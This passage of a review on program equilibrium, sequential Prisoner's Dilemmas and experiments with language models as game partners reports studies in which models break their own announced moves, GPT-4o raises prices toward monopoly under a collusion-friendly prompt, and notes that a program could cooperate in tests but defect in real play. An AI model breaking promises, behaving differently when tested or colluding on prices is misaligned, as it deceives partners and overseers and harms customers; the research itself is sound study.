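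Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since Alice can't get more than 1 if Bob submits a program that always defects. The owners therefore have to predict each other's choice of program, and the programs have to match exactly, since even an extra space in one copy is enough to prevent cooperation. J. V. Howard foresaw that many slightly different versions would appear, each cooperating only with exact copies of itself. He suggested comparing only the part of the code that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs that differ in other ways could still cooperate.

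Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example where cooperation that depends on the programs being identical might fail. Two charitable funds, both run by AI systems with public code, have $10,000 each to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each gets 40,000 units if both spend on global warming and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. If only one cleans its streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each fund's program may contain code for its own causes, so the two programs are unlikely to be identical.

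Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program in 2019. One time in a hundred, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has the same 1 per cent chance of cooperating outright, so the chain ends after 100 runs on average. Fewer than one chain in 20,000 goes beyond 1,000 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the real player.

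If an opponent cooperates with this program with probability x, the opponent gets on average

1 + 4(0.01 + 0.99x) − x = 1.04 + 2.96x

This is highest when x is 1, so the opponent's owner does best by choosing a program that always cooperates, and gets 4. A program that always defects gets 1.04 and leaves Oesterheld's program only 0.01 worse off than mutual defection would. The two programs don't need to resemble each other, because Oesterheld's program responds to what its opponent does, not to how its opponent's code looks. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove, within a limited number of steps, that the opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

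### Running the second program

When the players take turns, the loop disappears as long as the second program's reply depends only on the first mover's move. The second program then never reads the first mover's code, so simulating it doesn't start another simulation. The first mover can run the second program on "cooperate" before choosing a move. Cooperating will earn the first mover 4 if the output is "cooperate" and 0 if it is "defect". Because the first mover knows the reply, it no longer has to compare a probability with the trust threshold of 1/4.

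Only the second mover has to be a readable program. The first mover can be a person, or a program whose owner keeps the code secret, because the second mover responds to a move that has already happened. In simultaneous play, each of Oesterheld's programs needs access to the other's code.

Taking turns also makes it easier for the owners to choose a program. Suppose the owner of the second program publishes it, and a selfish first mover tests it on both "cooperate" and "defect" before choosing. If the program imitates, the first mover cooperates and the owner gets 4. If it always defects, the owner gets 1. If it always cooperates or does the opposite, the first mover defects, the program cooperates in reply and the owner gets 0. The owner should therefore publish the program that imitates. In the simultaneous program game, two owners could both submit defectors and neither would have a reason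 to change, but here an owner who has published a defector can gain 3 by replacing it with an imitator.

The loop can recur if the second program reads the first program's code as well as its move. Suppose the second program reciprocates cooperation only if the first mover would have defected against an unreliable partner. To test this, it may have to run the first mover's program, which in turn runs the second program. An owner who wants a first mover to trust their program therefore has a reason to write a simple one that responds only to the move.

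J. V. Howard described how one-sided prediction can also work in simultaneous play. A program on a fast computer always has time to simulate a program on a slow computer, and it makes the same move. In effect, it is a second mover that imitates the first, although both programs move at once. The slow program can't simulate the fast one, but it can contain a copy of the fast program's code and cooperate when its opponent's code matches. The slow program then gets 4 by cooperating and would get 1 by defecting, because the fast program copies its move.

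In a population with one type of fast program and several types of slow ones, the slow programs cooperate with their own type and with the fast programs, but not with other slow types. The fast programs do best because every opponent cooperates with them. No program can have this advantage over all others, because a program with more computing time could predict it.

### Danielson's two cooperators

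Peter Danielson treated strategies as programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote his agents in Prolog, a logic programming language, and made them able to recognise one another's strategies. On his approach, a conditional strategy defines a kind of player and is not an intention that a player forms during the game and might abandon.

Two of Danielson's agents did well against a wide variety of opponents. The conditional cooperator, which he based on Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in response. The reciprocal cooperator follows Danielson's stricter principle, so it also defects against anyone who would cooperate no matter what it did. Danielson wrote approximations of both rules that cooperate with their own copies, to avoid a deadlock.

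A first mover that can run the second mover's program can easily follow both rules in the sequential game, which philosophers also call the extended dilemma.

| Second program | Conditional cooperator as first mover | Reciprocal cooperator as first mover |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates, gets 4 | Defects, gets 5 |
| Always defects | Defects, gets 1 | Defects, gets 1 |
| Imitates | Cooperates, gets 4 | Cooperates, gets 4 |

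When the reciprocal cooperator moves first, it makes the same moves as a selfish player that has read the second program. When it moves second, it cooperates if the first mover cooperated because it checked that its partner would reciprocate, whereas a selfish player would defect and get 5. The conditional cooperator gives up some payoff in both positions, because when it moves first it also declines to exploit a second mover that always cooperates.

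Philipps (1994) reports in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". In Philipps's example, a conditionally cooperative merchant sells to everyone at a fair price, while a reciprocally cooperative merchant gives a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

Danielson replied with an evolutionary argument. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, whom defectors then exploit. Reciprocal cooperators refuse to give that support and so deprive defectors of their victims. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, an example he takes from Gauthier.

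A small calculation supports Danielson's account of what would happen. Suppose 60 per cent of a population always cooperate, 30 per cent always defect and the remaining 10 per cent are either conditional or reciprocal cooperators. The players move simultaneously, and the conditional and reciprocal cooperators recognise every opponent correctly. The average payoffs are:

| | If the 10 per cent are conditional cooperators | If they are reciprocal cooperators |
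|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| **Always defect** | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| **The 10 per cent** | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Conditional cooperators do worse than defectors whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones by more than three to one, as they do here. Reciprocal cooperators do better than defectors whatever the proportions, because they exploit unconditional cooperators just as defectors do and also cooperate with each other.

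If the players that earn more become more common, conditional cooperators may still win. While defectors remain, conditional cooperators earn more than unconditional ones, so the ratio of unconditional to conditional cooperators falls until defecting no longer earns more than cooperating. But once the defectors have gone, both kinds of cooperator earn the same, and unconditional cooperators may by chance become common enough for defectors to return. A population of reciprocal cooperators doesn't have this weakness, because they drive out unconditional cooperators as well.

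Philipps thought the argument failed when applied to people, because someone could use the same reasoning to argue for getting rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis would have nobody to attack. He concluded that Danielson had not derived morality from rationality. Danielson's reply also seems to miss Gauthier's objection. It explains why reciprocal cooperators would replace defectors, but Gauthier objected that reciprocal cooperators themselves exploit harmless people in the meantime.

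The objection has less force when the victim is a program whose owner can rewrite it. A trusting person may not be able to change so easily. An owner whose program always cooperates gets 0 from a reciprocal cooperator that moves first, but can get 4 by changing the program to one that imitates. This gives the owner a reason to make the change, whereas the owner gets 4 from a conditional cooperator with either program.

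In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) later simulated agents with different reciprocal preferences playing a variety of games. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had found that many reciprocal strategies could survive evolution, but expected fewer to survive competition with one another. In Danielson's simulations, the best possible cooperation required reciprocity, but reciprocity did not guarantee it. In some runs the agents raced for the "moral high ground", in some their preferences went through unstable cycles, and in some hierarchies formed as some cooperators exploited others. Danielson concluded that interactions based on reciprocity are likely to be complex, to fall short of the best outcome and to resist change. Populations of reciprocators may therefore be less stable than the table suggests.

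### How commitment divides the gains

The owner of a second program that imitates gets 4, but can get more with a program that returns cooperation only some of the time. If it does so with probability p, the average payoffs after a cooperative first move are

first mover: 4p

second mover: 4p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − p

A selfish first mover cooperates if 4p is greater than 1, which means p must be above the trust threshold of 1/4. By choosing p just above 1/4, the second mover earns nearly 4.75 and leaves the first mover barely better off than if both had defected.

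| Probability of returning cooperation | First mover gets | Second mover gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.04 | 4.74 | 5.78 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4.25 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Each time p falls by 0.01, the second mover gains 0.01, but the first mover loses 0.04.

*Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan, 2019) presents this arrangement as a form of leadership. In standard economic models, the leader moves first and the follower chooses the best reply. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves both players with a payoff of 1. In this arrangement, the leader announces how it will respond, lets the follower move first and then replies. Nigel Howard had already studied the fair version, in which the leader always answers cooperation with cooperation. Before Howard, Thomas Schelling had mentioned promises to respond with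 a certain probability.

A leader that makes cooperation only barely worthwhile for the follower may find that nobody follows. Babajanyan and colleagues compare such an offer to one in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People routinely reject an offer of 1 per cent, although it is better than nothing. They may also refuse to cooperate with a partner that announces it will betray them three times out of four.

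A small margin is also hard to verify without reading the code. A first mover who can only run the program would need nearly 7,700 trials for the difference between 0.26 and 0.25 to equal two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out chance. Sixteen trials would be enough if the probability were 0.5 instead of 0.26.

Babajanyan and colleagues see something like this arrangement in Armenia's attempt to reduce corruption by paying officials more. The government cooperated by continuing to pay the bonus even though officials still took bribes some of the time, and it prosecuted them if they took too many. But the officials never announced how often they would take bribes, and prosecution is not part of the game, so the example shows at most that a government may keep cooperating with a partner that often defects.

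Babajanyan and colleagues also argue that unfair commitments can be more stable than fair ones when the players meet repeatedly and the follower punishes broken promises by defecting. An unfair leader who earns 4.75 per round loses 3.75 from each punishment, while a fair leader loses only 3. The follower also punishes an unfair leader more willingly, because it gives up almost nothing by defecting. According to their formula, a fair leader keeps its word if more than one in three broken promises leads to a round of punishment, while one in 15 is enough for the unfair leader.

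The formula overstates the unfair leader's reliability because it uses 4.75 as the leader's payoff from honesty in the rounds when it breaks its promise. A leader can break its promise only in rounds when it is supposed to cooperate, and honesty earns 4 in those rounds. Breaking the promise therefore gains it 1, and deterring it takes at least four rounds of punishment for every 15 broken promises, which is still slightly better than one for every three. The follower also has to notice the broken promises, which takes a long record when the leader is entitled to defect three times out of four.

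The second mover gets the larger share here because it commits first. If the first mover's program becomes public before the owner of the second program writes hers, the first mover can gain the advantage instead. If the first program cooperates only with programs that are certain to return cooperation, the owner gets 4 by complying and 1 otherwise, so she gives up her probabilistic program. The first mover could also write a greedier program, which cooperates 26 per cent of the time with a second program that cooperates whatever move it sees, and never with any other. The owner would get 1.04 by complying, and the first mover would get 4.74. If both sides make demands like this and neither gives in, both get 1.

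Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more gradual way to commit, which they compare to disarmament. The players take turns giving up some of their options in steps the other can verify, and each continues because doing so encourages the other to do the same. The programs' owners could do this by alternately adding lines of code that rule out certain strategies. This process doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and working out whether it can is computationally hard in general.

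### What the code does not settle

Reading a program is useful only if that same program is the one that runs. After the first mover has cooperated, the owner of the second program gains 1 by replacing it with one that defects. The assurance problem therefore returns, with the owner in the place of the second mover. To solve it, the owner could hand the program to a third party who runs it for both players, or use a smart contract, which is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. In sequential play, only the second program needs this protection.

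The second program also mustn't be able to distinguish a test from the real game. It can't if its only input is the first player's move. But if it can also check the time or whether money has changed hands, it might cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. Reading the code might reveal this even if running it didn't.

A first mover who has read the right program may still lack information that the program will use. Suppose a supplier's program delivers the goods after payment if they are in stock and keeps the money if they aren't. The buyer can understand every line and still not know whether the goods are in stock. A selfish buyer should not pay if the chance that they are in stock is below 1/4.

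The supplier could disclose its stock, but disclosure can harm the party that makes it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first country proposes a division, and it offers little if it believes the second is probably weak. If the second is in fact strong, it refuses and they go to war. The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the location of a weak point, which the first country could then attack. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war whose losses both could have avoided.

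DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses its owner's private information only to programs committed to using it in an agreed way. In the example, the strong country would admit inspectors only if the other country's program ruled out an attack on the weak point. If a program deviates from the agreement, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with such programs can reach any feasible outcome in which each gets at least as much as it could secure against the others' punishment. These outcomes include all the efficient ones. The result assumes that the programs can read each other, make binding commitments and verify what they disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that systems at the time were not capable of this degree of transparency and commitment.

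Systems that learn from data are harder to read than the short programs in these examples. A trained neural network consists largely of numbers, so a reader won't find an instruction such as "imitate" in it. A first mover with a copy of the network could still run it on "cooperate", but its reply might also depend on other parts of the input. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that the theory of program equilibrium assumes that rational owners choose the programs, and leaves open how an agent could learn to cooperate in this way by itself.

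In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) studied this question with pairs of learning agents that could predict how their opponent would play. To keep the agents from predicting each other endlessly, he required each one to ignore its opponent with at least a small probability, as Oesterheld's program does. The agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, adjusting their strategies after each game. Agents that treated the opponent's strategy as fixed while adjusting their own always learned to defect. Agents that accounted for how their adjustments would affect the opponent's next adjustment reliably learned to cooperate, and some of their strategies resembled Oesterheld's program.

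The same learners did much worse in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The game has two equilibria, one favouring each driver, and each learner tried to push its opponent towards the one it preferred. Sometimes neither swerved, which is the worst outcome for both. Owners who compete to make the first binding demand in a program game run a similar risk.

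## Language models and people as partners

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, continues whatever text it receives. Its internal workings, like those of other neural networks, are hard to interpret, so researchers describe the game in a prompt (the text they give the model) and record its choice. They repeat the prompt many times because the answers vary. There is often no real partner and no money at stake, so these experiments mostly show how a model chooses when it has only a description of the other player.

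### Models in both roles

In *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the game that Miettinen and colleagues' Zurich students had played, with payoffs T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5. They used a single prompt to ask for the model's first move, its reply to each possible first move and its forecast of a human partner's replies, and ran the prompt 200 times with each model.

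In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs. They ran 50 sessions, put each game in a separate conversation and didn't tell the model who its partner was. They compared its choices with those of 112 people whom Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had tested in the same games. The table shows how often each group cooperated, in per cent.

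| | As first mover | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 24 | 65 | 70 |
| **GPT-4** | 88 | 93 | 69 |
| **Zurich students** | 57 | 47 | 16 |
| **GPT-4o** | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| **Van Leeuwen and Alger's participants** | 30 | 31 | 6 |

All three models returned cooperation more often than people did, but only GPT-4o gave a selfish first mover a good reason to cooperate. Against GPT-4, such a player would average about 28 by cooperating and 37 by defecting, because GPT-4 usually cooperated with defectors too, while GPT-4o almost never did.

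GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs. It returned cooperation at least 90 per cent of the time in all six games. By contrast, 15 per cent of people returned cooperation when T was 90 and R was 45, and half did when T was 80 and R was 75.

Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models built for science, mathematics and coding. Both almost never cooperated, in either role. A first mover who knows only that its partner is an OpenAI model can therefore predict very little about its reply. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the rates are a poor guide to how its current models behave.

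Trust games gave similar results. In Lu and colleagues' version, the sender either invested or didn't, and the receiver either returned a share or kept everything. GPT-4o invested 97 per cent of the time as sender and returned a share 95 per cent of the time as receiver, while people did so 44 and 33 per cent of the time.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Ou, Eikmans and colleagues used a trust game with more options. The sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which then tripled, and the receiver could return any amount. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they collected 600 to 700 single games for each combination of model and persona from the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. As senders, the models behaved much like the 82 women in an earlier experiment, but as receivers they differed more from people.

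### How much the wording matters

A persona is an instruction to play as a certain kind of person. Ou and colleagues gave each model a selfish persona, an unselfish one or none, and this affected how the models played more than the choice of model or game did. With selfish personas, all three models sent and returned less than people did, but still more than nothing.

Lu and colleagues found that personas changed GPT-4o less. They described it either as purely self-interested or as someone who also asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. It cooperated often under both descriptions, but its replies didn't follow the pattern that either one implies. Changing the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made no difference. But when they used the exact instructions that the human participants had read, GPT-4o also cooperated after a defection. The owner of such an agent could turn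 a careful second mover into one that is easy to exploit by rewording its instructions.

Even the handling of invalid answers can affect the results. Lu and colleagues discarded the 3.2 per cent of answers that didn't fit the required format. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) records a defection in its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the model twice fails to give a valid answer. A model that is bad at following the format would then look untrustworthy. A real trading partner might not care whether the model defected or failed to answer properly, since it doesn't get its goods in either case.

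Training changes replies more reliably than instructions do. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas. One version learned from choices that maximised its own payoff, and the other from choices that gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if its partner behaved as it did. In these games, the first version never cooperated after its partner had cooperated, while the second did so 89 per cent of the time.

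The selfish version cooperated as first mover in every session, although defecting would have earned it more by its own forecasts. Lu and colleagues suspect their examples included too many games in which cooperating first was the right choice. The selfish version also returned a share in 55 per cent of trust games, where a selfish receiver would keep everything. Training that makes an agent selfish in one role or game may not make it selfish in another.

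### Whether models keep their promises

The replies in the table are the most direct evidence on assurance, because the partner in the prompt has already cooperated. But the models made no promises in those games, and most experiments in which they do make promises use simultaneous moves. A model that breaks its word in those experiments may therefore be protecting itself from a partner it expects to defect too.

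In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its move. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

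Some of these departures harmed nobody. When a model could gain only at the group's expense, it did so 38.4 per cent of the time on average. Shi and colleagues also chose the announcements themselves, and the prompt told the model to "maximize your outcome". A model that follows this instruction will break a promise that costs it money, so the results may show how well models follow instructions more than how they treat promises. The results are still worrying for a first mover, because many owners will tell their agents to get the best deal.

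Most models seldom acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so a first mover who could read that reasoning would often find no warning.

In a second experiment, the models wrote their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put five agents in a group for ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced a move and then chose one. Each model played each of the six games 20 times with copies of itself.

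One game, the diner's dilemma, is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The diners split the bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but each gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7 per cent of the time and earned 2. Llama-4-Maverick broke its announcement 98.4 per cent of the time, but it did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, so its groups averaged 2.99. A high rate of broken announcements therefore does not show that a model defects.

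Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of this game but only 6 per cent in the second. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, both Claude and GPT-5.2 broke at least 97 per cent of their announcements in the first round and far fewer later. Playing again with the same partners seems to have made the models' announcements more honest, though it may also have made them easier to keep. Strangers who trade once have only a first round, when these announcements were least reliable.

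No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude broke none of its announcements in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 61.9 per cent in one where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than nine in ten of the breaks already appeared in the model's private plan. An owner who can read an agent's plan before it acts may therefore be able to prevent the break, but the trading partner usually can't read the plan.

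Promises from a model that contributes little can also be fairly reliable. In the group games of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen contributed nothing when it played without communication. It made 143 explicit promises in the study and broke 13.3 per cent of them, a far higher rate than any other model's but much lower than the rates in Shi and colleagues' games.

### Last rounds and new versions

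The last round of a repeated game also tests promises, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. It behaved like the "imitators" in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

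These figures don't show how either model would respond to a cooperative first move. In a simultaneous last round, Gemini may defect because it predicts that its partner will defect, and some of Claude's partners had defected earlier in the game. To separate greed from fear, a researcher could tell the model in the last round that its partner has already cooperated in that round.

New versions of a model can behave very differently from earlier ones. Across all rounds of the cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Affonso makes the OpenAI decline look steeper by ending it with GPT-5 Nano, an even smaller model, at 1.5 per cent. Size seems to matter, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of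 the time, but cooperation fell sharply even among the three Mini models.

A record of good conduct under one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about how the next will behave. If an agent's owner can update the model without telling anyone, a partner who relied on last month's replies may be dealing with a different kind of player. A reputation system could attach each record to a particular version and set of instructions, though new versions would then start without any record.

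### Whether models forecast replies and act on them

GPT-4 predicted that 65 per cent of people would cooperate after the first mover cooperated, and 59 per cent after the first mover defected. The actual rates were 47 and 16 per cent. The error about replies to defection matters more to a first mover. On GPT-4's predictions, defecting would earn it 33.5 on average and cooperating only 21.3, yet it cooperated 88 per cent of the time. At the actual rates, the two moves earn almost the same, 16.4 for defecting and 16.8 for cooperating.

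GPT-4's first moves partly followed its forecasts. Bauer and colleagues found that when GPT-4 put the chance of a cooperative reply 10 percentage points higher, it was 9 points more likely to cooperate first, compared with 5 points for people. GPT-3.5's first moves showed no such connection.

A player who also cares about its partner's payoff might reasonably cooperate given GPT-4's forecasts. A model of fairness and efficiency fitted 97 per cent of GPT-4's answers and 79 per cent of people's. But it also fitted 72.5 per cent of choices that Bauer and colleagues generated at random, so it fits well partly because it is compatible with a wide range of behaviour.

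GPT-4o's forecasts can be checked more closely because Lu and colleagues varied the payoffs. The fifth column shows how much more a first mover would earn by cooperating than by defecting if GPT-4o's average forecasts were correct. The sixth shows the same difference calculated from how often people actually chose each reply.

| T | R | P | S | Gain from cooperating, on its forecasts | Gain, on people's replies | Cooperated first (%) |
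|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 15 | 10 | −7.0 | −7.3 | 94 |
| 90 | 55 | 20 | 10 | −1.1 | −5.2 | 98 |
| 80 | 65 | 25 | 20 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 90 | 65 | 25 | 10 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 94 |
| 80 | 75 | 30 | 20 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 98 |
| 90 | 75 | 30 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 98 |

GPT-4o's forecasts were far too high both for how many people would return cooperation and for how many would cooperate with a defector. These errors partly cancelled out, so the forecasts were a tolerable guide to when trusting people would raise its score. But GPT-4o made little use of them and cooperated almost every time, even in the first game, where its own forecasts implied that cooperating would lose it 7 points on average.

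High rates of first-move cooperation are therefore weak evidence that a model trusts its partner. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people in trust games sometimes send money even when the receiver can't return any, so they must be giving out of generosity. GPT-4o may also be generous, or it may cooperate out of a habit that has little to do with the other player.

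Models can do better when they have a partner's past moves to go on. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against 240 established strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of those strategies. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, the models adjusted within a few rounds. A first mover in a single exchange has no earlier rounds to learn from, though a good record of earlier deals might partly make up for that.

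Smaller models seem worse at distinguishing between kinds of partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models play 100 simultaneous rounds with either one partner or changing partners. People cooperate 56.1 per cent of the time with one partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners. Qwen cooperated in every round with both, and two other models cooperated more with changing partners, although there was less reason to expect anything in return.

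Predicting another company's model may be harder still. In *When Agents Lie*, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. In mixed groups, this difference produced a payoff gap in the first round that lasted all ten rounds. Seeing the results of each round did not correct the misunderstanding.

### When a person plays a machine

In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play one-shot games with either another person or an artificial agent. Participants expected the artificial agents to be as cooperative as people, but they returned the agents' cooperation less often and exploited them more. *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (Karpus et al., 2025) found the same difference in the United States but not in Japan.

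People who behave like this have as much reason to trust a machine as a person when they move first, because they think both are about equally likely to return cooperation. But if a machine moves first and cooperates, they may defect even when they would have returned a person's cooperation.

One explanation is that second movers put less weight on a machine's payoff than on a person's. With the payoffs used here, a second mover returns cooperation if the weight on the partner's payoff is above 1/5. Someone who gives a person's payoff a weight of 0.4 but a machine's only 0.1 will therefore return the person's cooperation and defect on the machine. Second movers seem to dislike leaving a partner badly off, and many people may doubt that a machine can be badly off.

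Usually, though, the owner bears a machine's losses. A person who cheats a shop's selling agent takes money from the shop. Reminding people of this might make them more willing to return cooperation, unless they also care less about companies than about people.

People reciprocate with a robot that is physically present. Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross (2023), in *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games*, had 70 people play 20 simultaneous rounds against Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with an expressive face. Participants were told that Cozmo's memory would be erased if it lost. The robot chose at random, cooperating in ten rounds and defecting in ten.

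The participants tended to copy the previous move of the robot, Cozmo. When mutual cooperation was more rewarding, they also cooperated more in the early rounds, though not over the whole game. They were generous to Cozmo only when their own scores were high.

People who copy a robot's move aren't necessarily being fair to it, because even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Hsieh and colleagues' experiment is therefore consistent with exploitation in one-shot games, and it can't show how people would treat a robot that had already cooperated.

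A machine that deals with people could do better by letting the person go first, provided that it reliably returns cooperation and the person can tell. If it has to go first, it could base its forecast on how people reply to machines. Suppose half of people return cooperation to a person, but only a fifth return it to a machine. With a trust threshold of 1/4, a person moving first should cooperate and a machine moving first should not.

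### Who should move second

Only the second mover has to give assurance, so it seems sensible for the party whose conduct is easier to verify or secure to move second. Buying and selling agents can test this rule, because somebody has to decide whether payment or delivery comes first.

Suppose a company's buying agent orders a small program that converts old invoices into a new format, and another company's selling agent writes it. A third party can hold the payment and release it automatically when the program passes an agreed test. It is harder to guarantee in advance that the seller will write a good program, so under the rule, delivery comes before payment.

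Suppose the buyer would pay after delivery 95 per cent of the time, because the system occasionally fails, while the seller would deliver a working program after payment only 60 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the two orders compare as follows:

| | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment first** | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| **Delivery first** | 4.05 | 3.8 | 7.85 |

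Delivery first gives a higher total, though the seller does worse and so may want a higher price. If sellers delivered only 20 per cent of the time after payment, the buyer would refuse to pay first and both would get 1, but delivery first would still work.

The rule can fail when the two parties risk different amounts. Suppose the seller has to write the program from scratch, so working without pay leaves it with −4 instead of 0. Its trust threshold rises to (1 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 62.5 per cent. If buyers pay 50 per cent of the time and sellers deliver 40 per cent of the time, the rule still puts the buyer second, and the seller refuses to start. A buyer who risks only 1 has a threshold of 25 per cent and would be willing to pay first. The seller should then go second, even though it is less reliable, because the buyer has less to lose by going first.

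A seller that sends a copy of an existing program is in the opposite position. If it loses only 0.1 when a copy goes unpaid, its threshold is about 3 per cent, and it can go first with almost any buyer. The players should therefore compare each party's chance of replying well with the other's threshold. Ease of verification is a useful shortcut only when both risk similar amounts.

Even when a third party holds the money, someone still has to check the delivered program. If only the buyer can judge it, the buyer can reject good work and keep a copy. If the test is too easy, the seller can write a program that passes it and fails on real invoices. Having the seller deliver first works best when good work is hard to guarantee in advance but easy to recognise on delivery.

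Researchers have started to include such arrangements in tests of agents. In one *M3-BENCH* (2026) task, each player puts down a deposit of 2 and loses it if they break the agreement.

### What payment specifications do

Companies have published specifications for payments between software agents, and some of these specifications require the buyer to pay before the seller delivers. In x402, which Coinbase released in 2025, a server answers a request with the web's "Payment Required" code and a price. The buying program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. The server then checks the authorisation, collects the payment and returns the data.

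The seller moves second here, which is the reverse of what the rule recommends, because the specification secures the payment but not the delivery. This order may still be reasonable when each request costs a fraction of a cent, because the buyer can stop after the first bad response. For a single large purchase, the buyer would need some other reason to trust the seller.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, commits the seller more firmly. The merchant signs the contents and price of the shopping cart, and the customer signs to approve it. These signatures give a bank or card network evidence if the two later disagree. With a card payment, the buyer usually pays first, but the network can take the money back from the merchant, so the merchant has something like a deposit at stake. This fits the rule better because the merchant, who moves second, has an identifiable business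 and an account from which others can recover money.

A signed cart proves what the merchant promised, but not what arrived. A delivery record may be enough to prove that a parcel arrived. But two honest people might disagree about whether a seller of advice, research or writing did the job, and a signature can't settle that disagreement.

### Copies, shared owners and price-fixing

The order of moves can matter even when the buying and selling agents are copies of one model. Each could try to predict the other by asking what it would do itself, but copies can have different instructions and training. Lu and colleagues used 400 examples to turn GPT-4o from a second mover that returned cooperation 98 per cent of the time into one that never did. The first mover therefore needs to know that the other agent matches it in the respects that affect its choice, which is harder to check than the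 model's name.

Copies also share weaknesses. If a seller found wording that made one buying agent release its payment early, the same wording would probably work on its copies. Making copies second movers would then expose many buyers to the same trick at once.

One operator may run many agents, which weakens any reputation system. If an agent gains 1 by cheating and its operator can replace it with a new agent for 0.1, the operator still comes out 0.9 ahead. To prevent this, either a new identity has to cost more than 1 or the record has to follow the operator. An operator can also build up good records by having its agents trade with one another. If dishonest operators fake good records this way as often as honest ones earn them, a good record no longer helps tell the two apart.

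Better assurance can also help agents cooperate in ways that harm others. When two sellers cooperate to keep prices high, for example, their customers pay more. Lu and colleagues had their agents set prices in a repeated market with two sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o raised prices almost to the monopoly level, and the two retrained versions raised them less. When the prompt emphasised competition, GPT-4o's prices were still slightly above the competitive level, while the version trained to consider what would happen if everyone did the same set prices well below it.

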